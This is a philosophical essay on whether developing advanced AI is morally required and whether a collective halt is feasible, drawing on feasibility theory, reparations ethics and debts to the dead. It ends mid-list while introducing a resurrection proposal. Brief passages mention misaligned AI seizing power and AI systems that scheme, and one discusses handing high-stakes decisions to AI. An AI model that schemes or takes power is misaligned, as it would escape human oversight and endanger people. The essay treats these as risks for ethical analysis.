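# Whether developing advanced AI can be morally required, and whether a collective halt is feasible

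## The three claims and the terms needed to judge them

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most intellectual work. Superintelligence goes further: it would far exceed the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Several large companies openly aim to build such systems, and people who oppose stopping them tend to rely on one or more of these claims:

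1. Humanity has a moral duty to build advanced AI.
2. Advanced AI will arrive whatever any single company or country does.
3. The world cannot bring about a collective halt.

Someone could accept any one of the three claims and reject the other two, though the claims often appear together and seem to support one another. The duty to build is a moral claim, while the other two are predictions.

In June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called investing in AI development a "moral obligation" to ourselves and our children (Fortune, 2023). In October, his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) claimed that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have averted, had its development not been prevented, are "a form of murder".

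Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes the same two predictions, though he is more worried about AI than Andreessen is. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay mostly about AI's dangers, he says that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast". He calls the idea of stopping the technology, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. Andreessen and Amodei both have a stake in AI going ahead, which is a reason to check their premises but doesn't refute them.

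### Hopes and fears

The hopes for advanced AI centre on medicine. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects a well-behaved superintelligence to find cures for all diseases and develop therapies that return the old to youthful health. He also thinks it could help states avoid war and counter new bioweapons. Amodei expects about a century of scientific and economic progress within a decade. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he envisions a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", machines that work on their own without stopping and have Nobel-level ability in many fields, and he thinks they may be a year or two away. He grants that the trend behind this forecast might not hold.

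The fears come from the same abilities. Developers train these systems rather than writing out their goals, so a system may end up pursuing something its makers never intended, which researchers call misalignment. If the system is also more capable than the people overseeing it, they may get no chance to correct the mistake. Semafor highlighted three dangers from Amodei's essay. AI itself could seize power, and, even without misalignment, autocratic states could use AI for repression and individuals could use it to make bioweapons.

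The catastrophe probability is the chance that launching advanced AI kills everyone or nearly everyone. Estimates of it vary widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for a global ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think disaster is almost certain. Bostrom notes that others think much lower odds would justify an indefinite moratorium, and that they ask whether it could be responsible to expose humanity to even a 1-in-10 chance of annihilation.

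In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, David Klotz (2026) raises the less common worry that general intelligence is itself dangerous, even in a well-aligned system. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and already faces extinction risks of its own making, while horseshoe crabs have lasted over 450 million years without anything like general intelligence. The comparison casts doubt on the assumption that more intelligence must be good. But it seems a weak argument against a duty to build advanced AI, because how long a species lasts has little bearing on what anyone owes a person dying of cancer.

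### Permission, duty and outweighed duty

An act is permissible if doing it is not wrong, and required if failing to do it is wrong. An AI company defending its business usually needs to show only that developing AI is permissible. The claim that developing AI is required is much stronger, because anyone who refrains, such as an engineer who turns down a job at an AI laboratory, would then need an excuse.

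Showing that advanced AI would be beneficial does not by itself show that anyone has a duty to build it. Bostrom argues that existing people would live longer on average if superintelligence came fairly soon, which supports the claim that building it would be good for them. A duty to build it requires the further premise that someone must provide this benefit despite the risk.

That premise has two main possible sources, a moral debt and a duty of beneficence. A moral debt is what one party still owes a particular person or group for wronging them or taking a benefit from them. A duty of beneficence is a duty to do good for others whether or not one has wronged them. In either case, building AI would be a means of fulfilling the obligation, and the duty to build it would be only as strong as the evidence that no safer means would work.

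The strength of the duty relative to others also matters. A pro tanto duty has weight but can be outweighed by other duties. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch and comes across a car crash on the way should stop and help. The promise still counts, which is why they should apologize afterwards. The all-things-considered duty is what one must do after weighing every relevant reason, which in this case is to help at the crash.

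Suppose the needs of the sick give humanity a pro tanto duty to build advanced AI. We would have to weigh it against the duty not to endanger people who never agreed to the danger. Klotz adds a duty of caution: if we create a new kind of intelligent being, we become responsible for the conditions under which it can flourish. Someone could accept everything Andreessen believes about lives saved and still conclude, after weighing these duties, that building advanced AI is wrong. The pro tanto duty is therefore fairly easy to accept, but accepting it does very little to settle whether we should build.

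### Who could owe it

A duty must belong to an agent. Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, are willing to count organisations as well as individuals as agents, at least in a thin sense, and give the Australian government, Wal-Mart and the Rotary Club as examples. A researcher, a company and a state would therefore all qualify, though their options differ. A researcher can take a job or leave it, a company can train a model or decline to, and a state can fund, license or forbid.

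It is harder to treat humanity as an agent. Holly Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, imagines a vineyard whose grapes will soon go bad. A fruit-pickers' union can get them picked because it has a procedure for deciding as a group and coordinating its members. Scattered individuals, only one of whom is willing to help, have no such procedure, and Lawford-Smith does not count them as an agent. Humanity fails the same test, because eight billion people have no procedure for deciding as a group and coordinating their actions. "Humanity must build advanced AI" therefore gives no one a duty until someone turns it into duties for particular people and institutions. The same is true of "humanity must stop", so neither side can use the point against the other.

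Turning a shared duty into separate ones can go wrong. Zofia Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, discusses a case from the philosopher David Estlund in which a patient will die unless one doctor, Slice, cuts and another, Patch, stitches. Each is going golfing whatever the other does. Cutting without stitching would only make the death agonising, so neither ought to turn up alone. The patient dies, but it is hard to say who did wrong. Stemplowska argues that if the two cannot communicate, and each has good reason to expect the other to be absent, saving the patient was not feasible for them and neither violated a duty to operate.

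AI developers and governments can talk to each other, so they are not in that position. Lawford-Smith points out that individuals can sometimes form a collective if at least one other is willing. Whether the goal is to build safely or to stop, the most plausible duty for a single company or state may therefore be to help create a body that could decide.

Brennan and Southwood insist that the agent who ought to do something must be the same agent for whom it is feasible, and they warn that "we" can come to mean a larger or smaller group partway through an argument. For example, "we" usually means a country or a company in "we must build it first", but the whole world in "we could never all stop".

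### Halting, pausing, slowing and going first

A halt stops the development of more capable AI with no date set for resuming. A pause stops it for a limited time or until stated conditions are met. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, which makes it a halt, but Bostrom observes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Someone can therefore support a halt without believing that advanced AI should never exist.

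A slower pace means that development continues at a reduced rate. Amodei, who has doubts about stopping, defends a "slight moderation" of this sort, in which democracies would deny autocracies chips and chip-making equipment for a few years, then use the resulting lead to build more carefully. A pause can also apply to deployment rather than development. In many of the cases he models, Bostrom favors developing the capability quickly and then waiting briefly before full deployment.

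Unilateral restraint means that one company or country slows or stops while others remain free to continue. The term specifies who takes part but not for how long, so it covers a halt, a pause or a slower pace. Evidence that one company's pause achieved little applies to acting alone, and much less to a stop by all the main developers under an agreement.

### Feasible and likely

In *Political Feasibility*, Pablo Gilabert and Lawford-Smith start from the rough definition that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about. This depends on what "could" means. Brennan and Southwood reject bare possibility as too generous a test, since no law of logic or nature prevents someone with no medical knowledge from performing successful brain surgery. They reject likelihood as too strict, because it would wrongly rule out cases like that of a father so lazy that he will almost certainly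 miss his daughter's hockey game, although nothing prevents him from going and it would not even be difficult. They instead define feasibility as "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying".

Applied to AI, this splits a forecast into two parts. If a halt will not come about by accident, then

P(halt) = P(serious attempt) × P(halt | serious attempt)

and feasibility is the last term alone. Take some invented numbers. If the chance of a serious attempt is 5%, and the chance that such an attempt would succeed is 60%, the chance of a halt is 3%. A forecaster should bet heavily against it, and it would still be feasible. The reverse can happen too: every government might sincerely want a halt and fail because nobody could detect secret training.

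Lawford-Smith prefers to treat feasibility as a matter of degree. Hard constraints, such as the laws of nature, rule an outcome out. Soft constraints, such as economic systems, institutions and culture, only lower its chances. Her measure is

SF(O) = P(O | best action)

that is, the probability of the outcome O given the most effective action open to the agent. She assumes that this agent tries, because otherwise people could escape their obligations by being unwilling. Everyone else's motivation she counts among the soft constraints.

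So the answer depends on who is acting. Her example is emigration from North Korea, which is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to allow but not very feasible for Australia to accommodate. Likewise, China's unwillingness makes a halt less feasible for the United States acting alone, but if the two governments are acting together, the unwillingness of either is a failure to try, like the father's. Amodei gives two reasons to think authoritarian states would continue developing AI: it has enormous economic and military value, and no meaningful enforcement mechanism exists. The first mainly explains why a government might not try to halt. The second is a reason an attempt might fail even if every government tried, and only it would make a halt infeasible for all of them together.

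However, assuming that everyone tries can make a hard task look easy. Stemplowska gives the example of three billion people all touching their own noses next Tuesday. They would succeed if they all tried, but it is absurd to call this feasible, because they could not all learn what to do by then. On her own account, feasibility depends on whether some incentive would get the participants to do their parts, and whether they could know what those parts are without the offer itself telling them. Arguing that a halt is feasible because it would happen "if every laboratory just stopped" makes the same mistake. A serious attempt at a halt has to include the work of organising one, and its chances depend heavily on how many actors that work must reach.

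There is no settled threshold for how likely success must be for an outcome to count as feasible. Stemplowska assumes at least 50% but says she would accept another figure. Lawford-Smith thinks an outcome with low feasibility can still be worth pursuing if it would be good enough, which matters a great deal when the alternative might be extinction. Feasibility also depends on the deadline, because soft constraints can erode over time. Lawford-Smith recalls that people once asked whether emancipation was feasible, and slavery was later abolished. A halt within fifteen years could therefore be feasible even if a halt by next spring is not.

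### What does not follow

Brennan and Southwood defend the principle that an agent ought to do something only if it is feasible for that agent to do it. They add in a footnote that the principle does not create a duty to refrain from the infeasible thing. So if a halt is infeasible, nobody has a duty to bring it about, but there is even less reason to infer a duty to build advanced AI. A doctor who cannot cure a patient has no duty to cure him, but that does not give her a duty to make him worse. Usually, an agent who cannot do something ought to take the best option left. In Brennan and Southwood's example, a traveller who carelessly misses the only flight to a friend's wedding ought to call and apologise. If a halt is infeasible, a company's best option might be a pause, a slower pace, more safety work or refusing to take part.

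Philosophers also dispute whether a duty to halt lapses when a halt is infeasible. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a critic of the principle that "ought" implies "can", describes a man named Adams who promises to meet Brown at six but at five goes to a cinema 65 minutes away. By the time the film starts, Adams cannot keep his promise, but saying that he no longer ought to keep it seems far too lenient. Brennan and Southwood accept the principle, but they hold that feasibility limits our attitudes towards conduct much less than it limits duties to act, so we could still blame Adams. Developers who made a halt infeasible by racing would be in the same position as Adams.

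If building advanced AI is instead required, that still does not settle when or how to build it. A surgeon with a duty to operate may wait until the room is lit, and if the purpose of advanced AI is to benefit people, building a system that kills them does not fulfil the duty. Deaths during a delay are a serious reason for haste, but they require a separate argument, with estimates of the risk and how fast it falls. A duty to build eventually is compatible with a pause now, and even with a halt that a later generation lifts.

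The predictions do not entail each other either. One country that gives up fishing may save no fish, even if a treaty among all the fishing countries would save the stock. Conversely, one developer's restraint could change something even if a collective halt is out of reach, because others who develop AI only "nearly as fast" would get there later, and the delay might be useful.

The duty to build is also hard to reconcile with the claim that advanced AI is coming regardless. If it will arrive whatever any one company does, so will the cures, and no single company's refusal causes the deaths Andreessen has in mind. His charge of murder assumes that people can slow AI down. Someone who wants to hold both views has to make a weaker claim, that a particular builder would make advanced AI arrive sooner or go better than its rivals would, and this claim needs evidence about the builder.

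## The argument that moral debts require advanced AI

A duty to build advanced AI could rest on a moral debt, and meeting a debt is usually a stricter obligation than taking an opportunity to do good. If humanity owes something to those it has wronged, and only advanced AI could provide it, then refusing to build advanced AI would amount to withholding what they are owed.

Nobody seems to have published this argument in full. The closest popular expression is *Who will pay them back?* (2024), a set of 26 vignettes that the AI commentator Alan Thompson wrote with the chatbot Claude 3 Opus. Each describes someone in an AI-run future who suffered under the earlier system. Henry rationed his insulin because he couldn't afford enough, and childhood hunger stunted Rebecca's growth. Thompson repeatedly asks who will compensate them, but he doesn't argue that anyone owes them anything, or that their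 losses are a reason to build AI. The vignettes even pose a slight problem for the argument, because the characters remain uncompensated although machines have ended hunger and made medicine almost free.

The closest academic work to this argument is Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026). They argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including AI, but not that anyone must build it. They list historical injustice among the grounds for this claim that they do not develop.

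What follows is therefore a reconstruction, with five premises:

1. We owe unpaid debts to identifiable creditors.
2. Those debts have not lapsed.
3. We cannot settle them without advanced AI.
4. Whoever owes a debt must acquire the means to pay it.
5. No stronger duty forbids those means.

If all five are true, we have an all-things-considered duty to build. Without the fifth, the duty is only pro tanto.

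### How a debt differs from a duty of beneficence

Suppose a landlord wrongly keeps a tenant's $1,000 deposit. Giving $5,000 to a hospital might do more good than returning the deposit, but it would not repay the tenant. The amount the landlord owes depends on what he took, and only the tenant can forgive the debt. The landlord still owes the money even if the tenant has since become rich.

Duties of beneficence are looser, because the giver can usually choose whom to help and how, and has good reason to change the plan if there is a better use for the money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe a view on which the duties that go with positive human rights, such as the right to food, also leave people discretion over how to help. They point out that claims based on these rights end once everyone's basic needs are met. Debts don't end just because the creditor's needs are met. Lambrecht (2025),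 in *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, gives the example of people whose Jewish ancestors fled pogroms for North America. Many of them now live well, and he finds it counterintuitive that this alone would cancel any claim they have to redress.

Much of what people hope for from AI is a matter of beneficence rather than moral debt. A cure for dementia would help everyone with dementia, whether or not anyone had wronged them. Several of Thompson's characters are not owed a moral debt either. Grace lost two hours a day to traffic, but it is hard to name anyone who owes her those hours. Olivia has a stronger claim, because the state kept her father in prison for years over a small amount of cannabis after it had legalised the drug.

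One of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's arguments does involve something like a debt. AI developers rely on miners, teachers, public research and shared knowledge, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that everyone who contributes gets a fair return. If some don't, developers have taken a benefit without repaying it. But because this debt comes from building AI, it is a good reason to share the proceeds and hardly a reason to build AI in the first place.

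### Living creditors and lapsed debts

The moral debts philosophers discuss most are those owed to the descendants of enslaved and colonised people, and Jeremy Waldron is the best-known sceptic about these claims. The legal scholar Douglas Sanderson summarises Waldron's case in an abstract that Turtle Talk posted as *Douglas Sanderson's "Against Supercession"* (2011). By Sanderson's account, Waldron argues that nobody can verify how well off people would have been without the injustice, so nobody can know how to put them in that position. He also argues that entitlements fade over time, and that circumstances can change so much that something unjust becomes just.

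The point about changed circumstances is the Supersession Thesis. Waldron writes in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* that a situation that was unjust when someone brought it about may later be what justice requires. In his main example, one group steals another's land. Many generations later, the thieves' descendants have built their lives there and depend on the land to survive. Evicting them would be a serious new injustice, so the original owners' descendants no longer have a claim to the land's return.

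There are two good replies to Waldron. Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, argues that Waldron shows only that injustices can be superseded in limited circumstances, and that it isn't clear the colonisation of Australia meets the conditions. Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, distinguishes restitution, which is returning the thing taken, from reparation, which is making up for the wrong in other ways. Reparation can still be owed when restitution is impossible or no longer required. A thief who has destroyed a stolen bicycle can't return it but still owes the owner something, perhaps money and an apology. Similarly, the settlers' descendants might keep the land and still have to pay for its use, apologise and restore the other group's institutions of self-government.

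A harder problem comes from Derek Parfit's work on how our choices affect who exists. Lambrecht sets out the version that applies to historical wrongs:

- Someone has a claim to redress for a wrong only if the wrong injured them.
- An event cannot have injured someone who would never have existed without it, provided their life is worth living.
- Slavery changed history so much that nobody alive today would have been conceived without it.
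- Slavery therefore injured nobody now alive, and nobody now alive has a claim to redress for it.

Lambrecht rejects the opening premise. A man who sneaks into a house and sleeps in the absent owner's bed may do no harm, but he has still wronged the owner. If being wronged is enough for a claim, descendants don't have to prove that slavery left them worse off. Defenders of this view still have to explain how an act can wrong someone born a century later. Perhaps the descendants instead inherit a claim that their ancestors never collected, though in that case the people originally owed are dead.

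The debt argument doesn't need either answer, because some people were wronged during their own lifetimes. A Black American who was refused a mortgage by a bank on racist grounds in the 1960s already existed at the time and may still be alive, so Parfit's problem doesn't apply to that person's claim. Supersession is also much less plausible here, since Waldron is concerned with changes that take generations.

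The global poor are also living creditors, at least in part. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh report that one person in ten lives on the equivalent of less than $3 a day and that 150 million children have stunted growth. They blame some of this on trade rules that shelter industries in rich countries, and on a system that lets political elites sell off their countries' natural resources. If those rules wrongfully keep people poor, the debt is growing now. But poverty has other causes too, and to the extent that those explain it, the duty to help would be one of beneficence or fairness rather than repayment of a debt.

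Humanity may owe moral debts to farmed animals. In *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimates that tens of billions of them live in conditions we would call torture if people had to endure them. Animals can't demand payment or forgive a debt, but that doesn't rule out owing them something, since babies can't do either and a driver who injures a baby still owes it compensation. One objection is that farmed animals would not exist without farming. This has little force when an animal's life is not worth living, which is plausibly true of many caged hens. In any case, putting a hen in a cage harms a hen that already exists.

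Timing is a bigger problem. Chickens raised for meat live only weeks, so those in sheds today will be dead long before anyone could use advanced AI to compensate them.

Premises 1 and 2 therefore look true of at least some living people, and plausibly of animals. The size of the debts is much less clear. Lambrecht points out that we can explain why someone has a claim without knowing how much they should get. This uncertainty makes it difficult to show that the debts are too large to pay without AI, as premise 3 requires.

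### Whether only advanced AI could pay

Rich countries could make a large payment toward what they might owe the world's poor without any new technology. If roughly 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, giving each of them $3 a day would cost about $880 billion a year, less than 1% of world output. This estimate leaves out the cost of reaching people, which would raise it, but also their existing income and the lower prices in poor countries, which would reduce it. The payment would not settle everything rich countries might owe.

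Ending factory farming would likewise not compensate the animals it has already harmed, but it would stop the debt from growing. Bentham's Bulldog thinks nearly everyone opposes the suffering of farmed animals. He also observes that most people who realize they should give up meat or donate to effective charities still don't.

This suggests that the main obstacle is unwillingness. As with the lazy father who could easily get to his daughter's hockey game, a debtor who has the money but would rather keep it can't claim that payment is impossible.

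Gabriel and Kasirzadeh have a partial reply. Foreign aid comes with conditions and distortions, institutional reform can take decades, and the transfers that would make the world fairer are not happening. Technology can sometimes get around these obstacles, as they think mobile phones have done in poor countries. For an engineer who wants to help and can't persuade any government to pay, better technology may well be the best option.

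But the engineers who build AI usually don't owe the debt. A government that owes it can't excuse itself by citing its own refusal to pay, and an engineer who steps in because of that refusal is acting mostly out of beneficence. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think technology developers benefit from an unjust world economy and so may have a special reason to correct it, but those developers could start by giving money.

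Having the means to help also doesn't guarantee that people will get help. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give the example of the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s. The forceps could save women and babies in difficult births, but the family kept them secret for more than three generations to protect its business. In 1723, about a century after the Chamberlens developed theirs, a Flemish surgeon demonstrated a similar device in public, and within a decade forceps were part of standard practice. Similarly, a debtor who is unwilling to meet its moral debts might become much richer by acquiring a superintelligence and still be unwilling to meet them.

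A draft book chapter, *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, raises a related doubt about whether superintelligence would solve problems like poverty and climate change. These problems are hard partly because a huge number of people and institutions, each used to pursuing its own short-term interests, would have to behave differently, and a clever plan is of little use if they won't follow it. The chapter also argues that anyone is unlikely to build a useful superintelligence soon, but this argument relies mainly on research from 2024 and earlier, and AI has improved a lot since then. The argument about coordination has held up better. A superintelligence might be very good at getting people to cooperate, but many people would have other worries about a machine that could persuade whole countries.

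Premise 3 is most plausible for losses that money can't restore. Thompson's character John lost two fingers to an industrial saw in a factory with few protections. Perhaps only a superintelligence could work out how to regrow them in his lifetime. If John's employer owes him his fingers, the employer can't meet that obligation without such a breakthrough.

However, Harrison's distinction between restitution and reparation makes premise 3 harder to defend. The distinction supported old land claims by allowing other forms of redress when the original thing can't be returned. By the same reasoning, John's employer can make amends with money, care and an apology. Someone could insist that only full restoration ever settles a debt, which would support premise 3. But that would again expose premise 2 to Waldron's argument, which is strongest against giving back exactly what someone took.

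### Debts we cannot see

Advanced AI might also help by showing us whom we have wronged. The philosopher Evan Williams, whom Bentham's Bulldog quotes, challenges readers to find one society other than their own that did not oppress people for irrelevant reasons, start unnecessary wars or permit torture, and he doubts that there are any. Most of those societies did not see what they were doing wrong, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to see all of its own wrongs. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that we may be making a terrible mistake by ignoring the suffering of wild animals, which most people have never thought about.

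We can't make amends to creditors we don't recognise, however generous we are. But premise 1 was about identifiable creditors, so this is a separate argument, based on a duty to find out whom we have wronged. Such a duty is plausible, since someone who suspects they hit a cyclist on a dark road should stop and look.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) thinks AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, not just give moral advice, since people would probably ignore advice they found strange. Before that happens, he wants strong evidence that the systems are not scheming, are excellent at philosophy, and have stable preferences but are still willing to change their values for good reasons. They would also need to be intelligent enough for the decisions and have a record of good decisions in low-stakes settings, such as running a company.

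These conditions are demanding, so this is a poor argument for building quickly. Bentham's Bulldog says his essay is mainly about whether to hand over decisions, not when. He thinks we shouldn't do it until we are sure the systems are aligned, unless the alternative is worse. He says that in 500 years we will surely either know whether we have solved alignment or be dead. But he worries that trying to prevent a handover in the short term could make it less likely ever to happen.

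According to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the hope that a more intelligent AI would be more moral depends on three separate premises, and it would be foolish to bet humanity's future on all of them being true. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all three were true would be only about 51%. Even an AI with a recognisable moral code might disappoint us. For example, one with something like a Kantian morality might refuse to lie to people or kill them but care little whether they flourished.

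Bentham's Bulldog wants developers to aim for morality in AI and test for it, rather than assume that it comes with intelligence. For instance, they could ask professional philosophers whether an AI is better at philosophy than the best humans. This would probably catch bad reasoning, but if the AI reaches a conclusion that nearly all of those philosophers reject, they may not be able to tell whether it has found an error they missed or made one itself. He would first establish that the AI is good at philosophy and then trust it on the hard questions, as we trust experts in other fields. This is less reassuring because moral conclusions are harder to check than, say, weather forecasts.

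It is also unclear that looking for moral errors requires AI as powerful as skilled humans in most fields. Clay and Ontiveros argue that AI tools could affect philosophy as much as the arrival of writing did, and that philosophers have a prima facie obligation to put significant effort into helping develop them. This may be the closest anyone has come in print to deriving a duty to build AI from another duty. The obligation is modest, though, because it falls on philosophers, holds at least to the extent that they should be philosophising at all, and might be met with more limited tools. People have also found many moral errors without AI, including the possible one about wild animals.

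### The duty to acquire the means

Premise 4 sounds right in ordinary cases. Someone who owes rent, has no money and is able to work should look for a job. The fact that she can't pay now doesn't excuse her from looking.

But she doesn't have to sell a kidney to pay the debt, and she must not rob a bank. Nor should she spend the $50 she has on lottery tickets and tell the landlord she is acquiring the means to pay him. A more plausible premise is that a debtor must take reasonable and permissible steps that are likely to raise the money, and must pay what she can in the meantime. A company or government that neglects payments it could make now, on the grounds that AI will one day cover everything, closely resembles the tenant who buys lottery tickets.

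Philosophers have written little about this premise as it applies to technology. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh discuss the idea that when states fail to protect human rights, "waves of duty" spread outward until they reach whoever is best able to help. This implies that people who can already help should do so, but not that anyone should create a capacity that doesn't exist yet.

They also consider the objection that advanced technology costs too much for anyone to have a duty to provide it. They reply that we should weigh the cost against the gain, which could be enormous, though they acknowledge that some philosophers think the absolute cost matters too. The costs they have in mind are money, resources and effort, which are different in kind from a risk of killing the people one is trying to help.

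It is also possible to acquire the means without building them. A state that owes medical care to people it has injured could buy treatments that someone else invented. At most, premise 4 requires the state to ensure that the treatments become available, perhaps by funding ordinary medical research.

### Gambling with the creditor's life

Suppose a debtor who owes 100 can either pay 10 now and nothing later, or take a gamble with an 80% chance of paying all 100 and a 20% chance of killing the creditor. The 20% is illustrative, not an estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

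The expected payment is 80 from the gamble and only 10 from paying now. If all that mattered were how much of the debt gets paid, the gamble would win easily. But the creditor also cares about staying alive. Let L be the value of the rest of her life to her, in the same units as the debt. On average, the gamble is better for her only if

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × L > 10

which means that L must be less than 350. If her life is worth more to her than three and a half times the debt, the gamble is a bad deal for her. More generally, for a probability of death p, the gamble is better only if

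p < 90 / (100 + L)

If her life is worth 10,000, or a hundred times the debt, p has to be below about 0.9%.

In reality, the debtor might be able to pay the 10 first and then gamble for the remaining 90. This barely changes the result, since L would then have to be less than 360, but it means that the hope of paying everything later doesn't excuse withholding the 10. Developing AI doesn't stop a government from transferring money in the meantime.

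The gamble would be worth it for some creditors. Someone dying of a disease she caught through another person's negligence might have little to lose and decades to gain. But because the debt is owed to her, she can cancel it, postpone it or settle for less, and it seems she should also decide whether to risk her life for full compensation. If she would rather take the 10 and live, a debtor who gambles anyway wrongs her again, probably much more seriously than the first time, and if the gamble fails, no one will be left to compensate.

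Most of the human creditors could be asked whether they consent to the gamble, but no one has asked them. This makes them different from the unconscious patients a defender of the gamble might cite, whom surgeons operate on without consent, based on what the patients would probably want.

Asking would be difficult, because there are hundreds of millions of them and the risk from advanced AI would fall on everyone at once. Suppose 70% accept the gamble and 30% refuse. The people who accept can waive their own claim not to be endangered, but it's hard to see how they could waive anyone else's. (People who are owed nothing would face the same danger, which is a further problem.)

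Animals can't consent, but a vet may still perform a risky operation on a dog in severe pain, because someone has to decide for the dog. For a hen in terrible conditions, L might be zero or negative, in which case the formula favours the gamble. But no decent vet would perform a dangerous operation on a hen when she could let it out of the cage instead.

We should also be suspicious because the debtors stand to gain so much from the gamble. They would get the cures too, and some of them would get the profits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention that people may be owed compensation for facing risks from a new technology. If so, taking the gamble without consent would increase the debt even if everything went well.

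Premise 5 is therefore very doubtful while the risk is anywhere near 20% and the creditors haven't agreed to it. It would be more plausible if developers could show that the risk was tiny, which is a reason to work on safety first.

### Whether a machine can make amends

Suppose the gamble pays off and a superintelligence gives the creditors everything they lost. Have the debtors paid?

Whether help counts as redress depends more on who provides it and why than on whether a machine is used, since people routinely pay debts by bank transfer. Lambrecht notes that many philosophers think redress must come from the wrongdoer, and that help from anyone else is only third-party compensation. Suppose a government's soldiers blinded some villagers. If the government commissions an AI to restore their sight, pays for it and tells them why, it has made amends just as much as if it had hired surgeons.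 If a company on another continent releases a cure for blindness to the whole world, the villagers can see again, but the government has not made amends. A superintelligence that helped the villagers on its own initiative would be more like the company.

Someone other than the debtor can still settle some debts. If a friend pays a tenant's overdue rent, the landlord can't ask for it again. The cost of the villagers' treatment may be a debt of this kind, so once someone else has cured them, the government no longer owes them a cure.

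An apology is different because only the wrongdoer can give it. Lambrecht says apologies and acknowledgements of wrongdoing are often among the things victims demand most. If a government let an AI write its apology and no one in charge meant it, the villagers might reasonably feel that the government had not apologised at all.

Someone other than the debtor could therefore provide the part of a debt that AI could help with most, such as a cure. The debtor doesn't need advanced AI for the part that only it can provide. For example, the government could already offer the villagers a sincere apology.

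## Debts to the dead and proposals to bring them back

Suppose the villagers whom the soldiers blinded died a century ago. The government can no longer restore their sight, pay them or apologise to them. Roughly 100 billion people have died, and many suffered terrible wrongs that nobody ever put right. If we still owe them something, premise 3 of the debt argument looks much stronger than it did for the living, because even a willing government could not bring its victims back today, but perhaps a superintelligence could.

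### Whether we can owe the dead anything

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because we aren't dead while we exist and we no longer exist once we are dead. He wanted to cure people of the fear of death, but his argument is also a reason to doubt that we can owe the dead anything. If things can go well or badly only for someone who exists, nothing we do now can harm the villagers or make anything up to them.

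Yet most people think it would be wrong to break a promise to a friend the day after her funeral. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg explained this by saying that some interests survive death. He took harm to be a setback to a person's interests, and many interests don't depend on what the person experiences. A woman wrongly convicted of theft wants people to know she is innocent, which is different from wanting to feel that they know. Events after her death can still satisfy or defeat that interest.

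George Pitcher, another American philosopher, added that the harm falls on the woman while she was alive, not on her corpse, and that no cause has to work backwards in time. If the world ended during the next American president's term, the current president would already be the second-to-last, though nothing about him would have changed. Likewise, if nobody ever clears the woman's name, it was already true during her life that her hope would fail.

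This account is plausible for promises, reputations and unfinished projects, and it means we can settle some debts to the dead without new technology. Britain convicted the mathematician Alan Turing for homosexual acts and pardoned him in 2013, 59 years after his death. The pardon arguably did something for him, though far less than Britain owed him. But interests that survive death don't cover much of what the worst-treated people lost. A girl who starved wanted food, and nothing anyone does later can change the fact that she didn't get it.

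The German philosophers Walter Benjamin and Max Horkheimer disagreed in 1937 about whether such injustices are over. Benjamin held that the past is incomplete. Horkheimer wrote to him that past injustice is over, that the murdered really are dead, and that anyone who took Benjamin's idea completely seriously would have to believe in the Last Judgment. Benjamin replied in his notes that remembrance can reopen suffering that historians treat as finished, and he accepted that this was a kind of theology.

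Horkheimer seems right that the suffering itself is over, and remembering a murdered man doesn't give him anything. But a victim can still have a claim after the event is over, just as a thief still owes the money after the theft. Whether the claim still matters may then depend on whether anyone could ever satisfy it.

### Fedorov's Common Task

Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903, thought the living could and must settle their debt to the dead. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov (1829—1903)*, he held that humanity should use science to physically resurrect everyone who has ever died, which he called the common task. Chepurin and Dubilet (2023) explain in *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons* that he saw this as a duty the living owe collectively to the dead, and that he wanted to rebuild schools, museums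 and scientific research around cemeteries.

Fedorov had two main reasons, and the first was love. He argued that we can replace a comrade or a fellow citizen but not someone we love, and that a memory of a dead parent is not the parent, so loving one's ancestors means grieving for them and working to get them back. His second reason was that each generation lives at the expense of earlier ones and then calls the result progress. He described progress as "true hell", and Chepurin and Dubilet note how close this comes to Benjamin.

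The second reason fits the definition of a moral debt, since the living have benefited from people who got little in return. The first reason applies to every ancestor, whether or not anyone wronged them, so Fedorov would resurrect slave owners as well as slaves.

In the fourth part of *Вопрос о братстве, или родстве* (The Question of Brotherhood, or Kinship), Nikolai Fyodorov dismissed attempts to reconstruct the past only in thought, from old monuments and texts, as "dead" or "imaginary" resurrection. He also complained that science had become subordinate to commerce and so could not bring about a real resurrection. He probably would not have trusted an AI company to do it either.

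Fedorov had no workable method. According to Turchin and Chernyakov's *Classification of Approaches to Technological Resurrection*, he proposed collecting the atoms of the dead. But living bodies constantly replace their atoms, so recovering the original ones seems neither necessary nor sufficient. Modern proposals involve recovering information instead.

### Simulating everyone who ever lived

The most developed proposal comes from Alexey Turchin, who writes about life extension and the risks of AI. Turchin, in *You Only Live Twice*, describes six steps:

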